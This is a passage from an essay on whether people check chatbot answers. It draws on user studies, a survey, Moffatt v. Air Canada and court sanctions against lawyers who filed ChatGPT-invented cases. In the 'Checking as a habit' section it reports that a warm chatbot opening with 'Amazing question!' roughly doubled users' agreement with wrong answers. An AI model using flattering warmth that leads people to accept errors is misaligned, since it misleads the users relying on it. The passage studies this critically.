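Brands can mislead in a similar way. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* covers chatbots that companies, hospitals and other organisations offer to the public. It warns that promoting these chatbots as reliable or already vetted encourages users to treat their output as checked. It cites DoNotPay, on which the US Federal Trade Commission imposed a $193,000 penalty for marketing a chatbot as equivalent to a human lawyer without evidence. One interviewee in Warren and colleagues' study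 took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had done the checking, and a familiar logo might have the same effect.

There is little evidence on whether it does. The review found few direct studies of how people use organisations' own chatbots, and calls the effect of branding understudied. It also distinguishes between doubting an answer, trying to verify it and relying on it, which researchers often conflate. Nearly all the studies it covers measured reliance, and far fewer measured doubt or verification. If people relied more on a bank's chatbot than on an unbranded one, we still wouldn't know whether they had fewer doubts or had the same doubts but didn't act on them.

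### Checking as a habit

Many people seem to have a policy about checking, whether or not they chose it. In *The Decision to Verify*, Mert Yazan, Frederik Situmeang and Suzan Verberne asked 199 people six hard factual questions, such as which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and each person saw three right answers and three wrong ones. People could question the chatbot further, press a button to search Google or use any other source. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

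For every one of the six questions, the same 82 people opened at least one page that was not an AI tool or summary. Another 63 never opened one, and only 54 checked some answers this way and not others. But when the researchers asked people how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 described checking selectively. Some of them may have varied their use of AI sources, which the 54 doesn't count, but people may still be less selective than they think.

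Users needed to check the wrong answers more than the right ones, and there was no sign that they did. They were more likely to open an ordinary web page when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot, but this suspicion was a poor guide because it also led them to reject many right answers.

Trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor the researchers measured. People who trusted chatbots less were much more likely to open ordinary pages. One participant who used ChatGPT throughout the day wrote, "I kind of blindly trust it". The researchers treat this trust as something people brought to the experiment, but they measured it afterwards. Someone who checked six answers and found that three were wrong would probably report less trust. So some of the link may come from checking lowering people's trust, and we can't tell how much.

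People who opened more ordinary pages were not more accurate. This is less surprising because the researchers chose the most common misleading answers in search results as the chatbot's wrong answers. For the mirror question, the right answer was bottlenose dolphins, but the chatbot's wrong answer, Asian elephants, also appeared on many websites, so a quick search was not an independent check.

People who consulted other AI tools did better, and Yazan and colleagues suggest consulting them as an alternative way to verify answers. The evidence for this is weak, however, because individuals did no better on questions where they used these tools more than usual. The people who used them may simply have been better at this kind of task.

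Half the participants saw a warm version of the chatbot, which began with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Warmth made no clear difference to how often they checked, but when the chatbot was wrong, it roughly doubled the odds that they would agree with it. The researchers emphasise this result because the effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers. The estimated effect for right answers was almost as large and only just missed significance, so it is probably safer to conclude that warmth makes people agree more in general. That would still be a problem, because they would accept more errors. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining their decisions.

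The experiment may overstate how often people check. Every question had a search button beside it, and most people who were invited dropped out when they learned they had to install a tracker, so those who stayed may not be typical.

*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) instead found almost no relationship between trusting a chatbot and double-checking information, with a correlation of 0.01. In a survey of 153 people, most of them students who used chatbots every day, 67% agreed that they double-checked information before acting on it, while only 37% agreed that they generally trusted a chatbot's answers. One participant said they usually trusted the chatbot when it had all the necessary data, but always checked the response. Pyae therefore describes checking as a routine, like proofreading, that people can combine with trust.

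This is an appealing answer to the problem of the babysitter. A user who always looks up legal deadlines needn't doubt the chatbot, just as a writer who proofreads every page needn't think she is careless. But the survey is weak evidence that trust makes no difference, because it measured trust and checking with one statement each and relied on people's own reports. When Pyae left out five people who gave the same response to every item, the correlation changed to −0.12. This could still be due to chance, but it is also compatible with a modest tendency for trusting people to check less. The behaviour recorded in *The Decision to Verify* suggests a much stronger tendency.

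A routine can also waste effort. Pyae's participants most often said they always verified factual content (68%), followed by numbers (52%) and work-related output (48%). "Factual content" includes both notice periods and film times. A more useful routine would depend on how much harm a mistake could do. The tenant could decide to check anything about her rent, her health or her legal rights, and accept the rest unless something seems wrong. She would then check the notice period even if it didn't seem suspicious.

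### Who answers for an unchecked error

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline's chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied within days, but Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

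Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also pointed out that another page of the site gave the correct rule, but the tribunal said the airline had not explained why customers should have to double-check one part of its website against another. The tribunal found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot.

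The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's reply linked to the correct page. If a minute of Moffatt's time was worth 40 cents and the page would have exposed any mistake, clicking was worthwhile as long as the chance of an error was more than about one in 1,600. By the decision rule, Moffatt should have clicked. But the tribunal only had to decide who should pay if nobody checks, which is a separate question from whether checking is prudent. Moffatt won, but had to wait 15 months for the decision.

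The case doesn't settle whether contract terms or warnings can protect a company. Air Canada claimed that its contract terms protected it but didn't give the tribunal a copy, so the tribunal had no reason to decide whether such terms could work. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites the case to argue that disclaimers seem to give organisations only limited protection. That reads too much into the decision, which doesn't mention any warning on the chatbot. A company that had told customers to confirm every answer might have had a better defence.

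Such a warning might protect the company without making anyone check. The review describes a randomised trial in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another study, warning people about AI as a source lowered their general trust in it but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims. Describing where a system tends to fail worked better. A warning such as "This assistant often gets refund deadlines wrong" would have given Moffatt a reason to click on the link, but few companies would want to publish one like it.

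Courts have been much less forgiving of professionals who don't check. The review cites *Zhang v Chen* (2024), in which a lawyer in a custody dispute filed cases invented by ChatGPT. A British Columbia court ordered her to pay costs and audit all her files. In *Ko v Li* (2025), an Ontario judge ordered a lawyer to show why she should not be held in contempt over false citations. These decisions are consistent with the Moffatt tribunal's, because a customer may reasonably take an airline's word about its own fares, but a lawyer who signs a court filing vouches for it herself and can't pass that responsibility on to a chatbot.

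The tenant's position depends on whose chatbot she asked. If it was on her landlord's website, her case would look much like Moffatt's, since the landlord would be demanding rent that his own chatbot had told her she wouldn't owe. She would have a harder time if she asked ChatGPT, because OpenAI is not her landlord, has never seen her lease and has told her to verify important information. To succeed with a claim like Moffatt's, she would have to show that OpenAI owed her a duty of care and that she was reasonable to rely on the answer. She is much less likely to get her $1,500 back, so she has more reason to spend ten minutes reading the lease.
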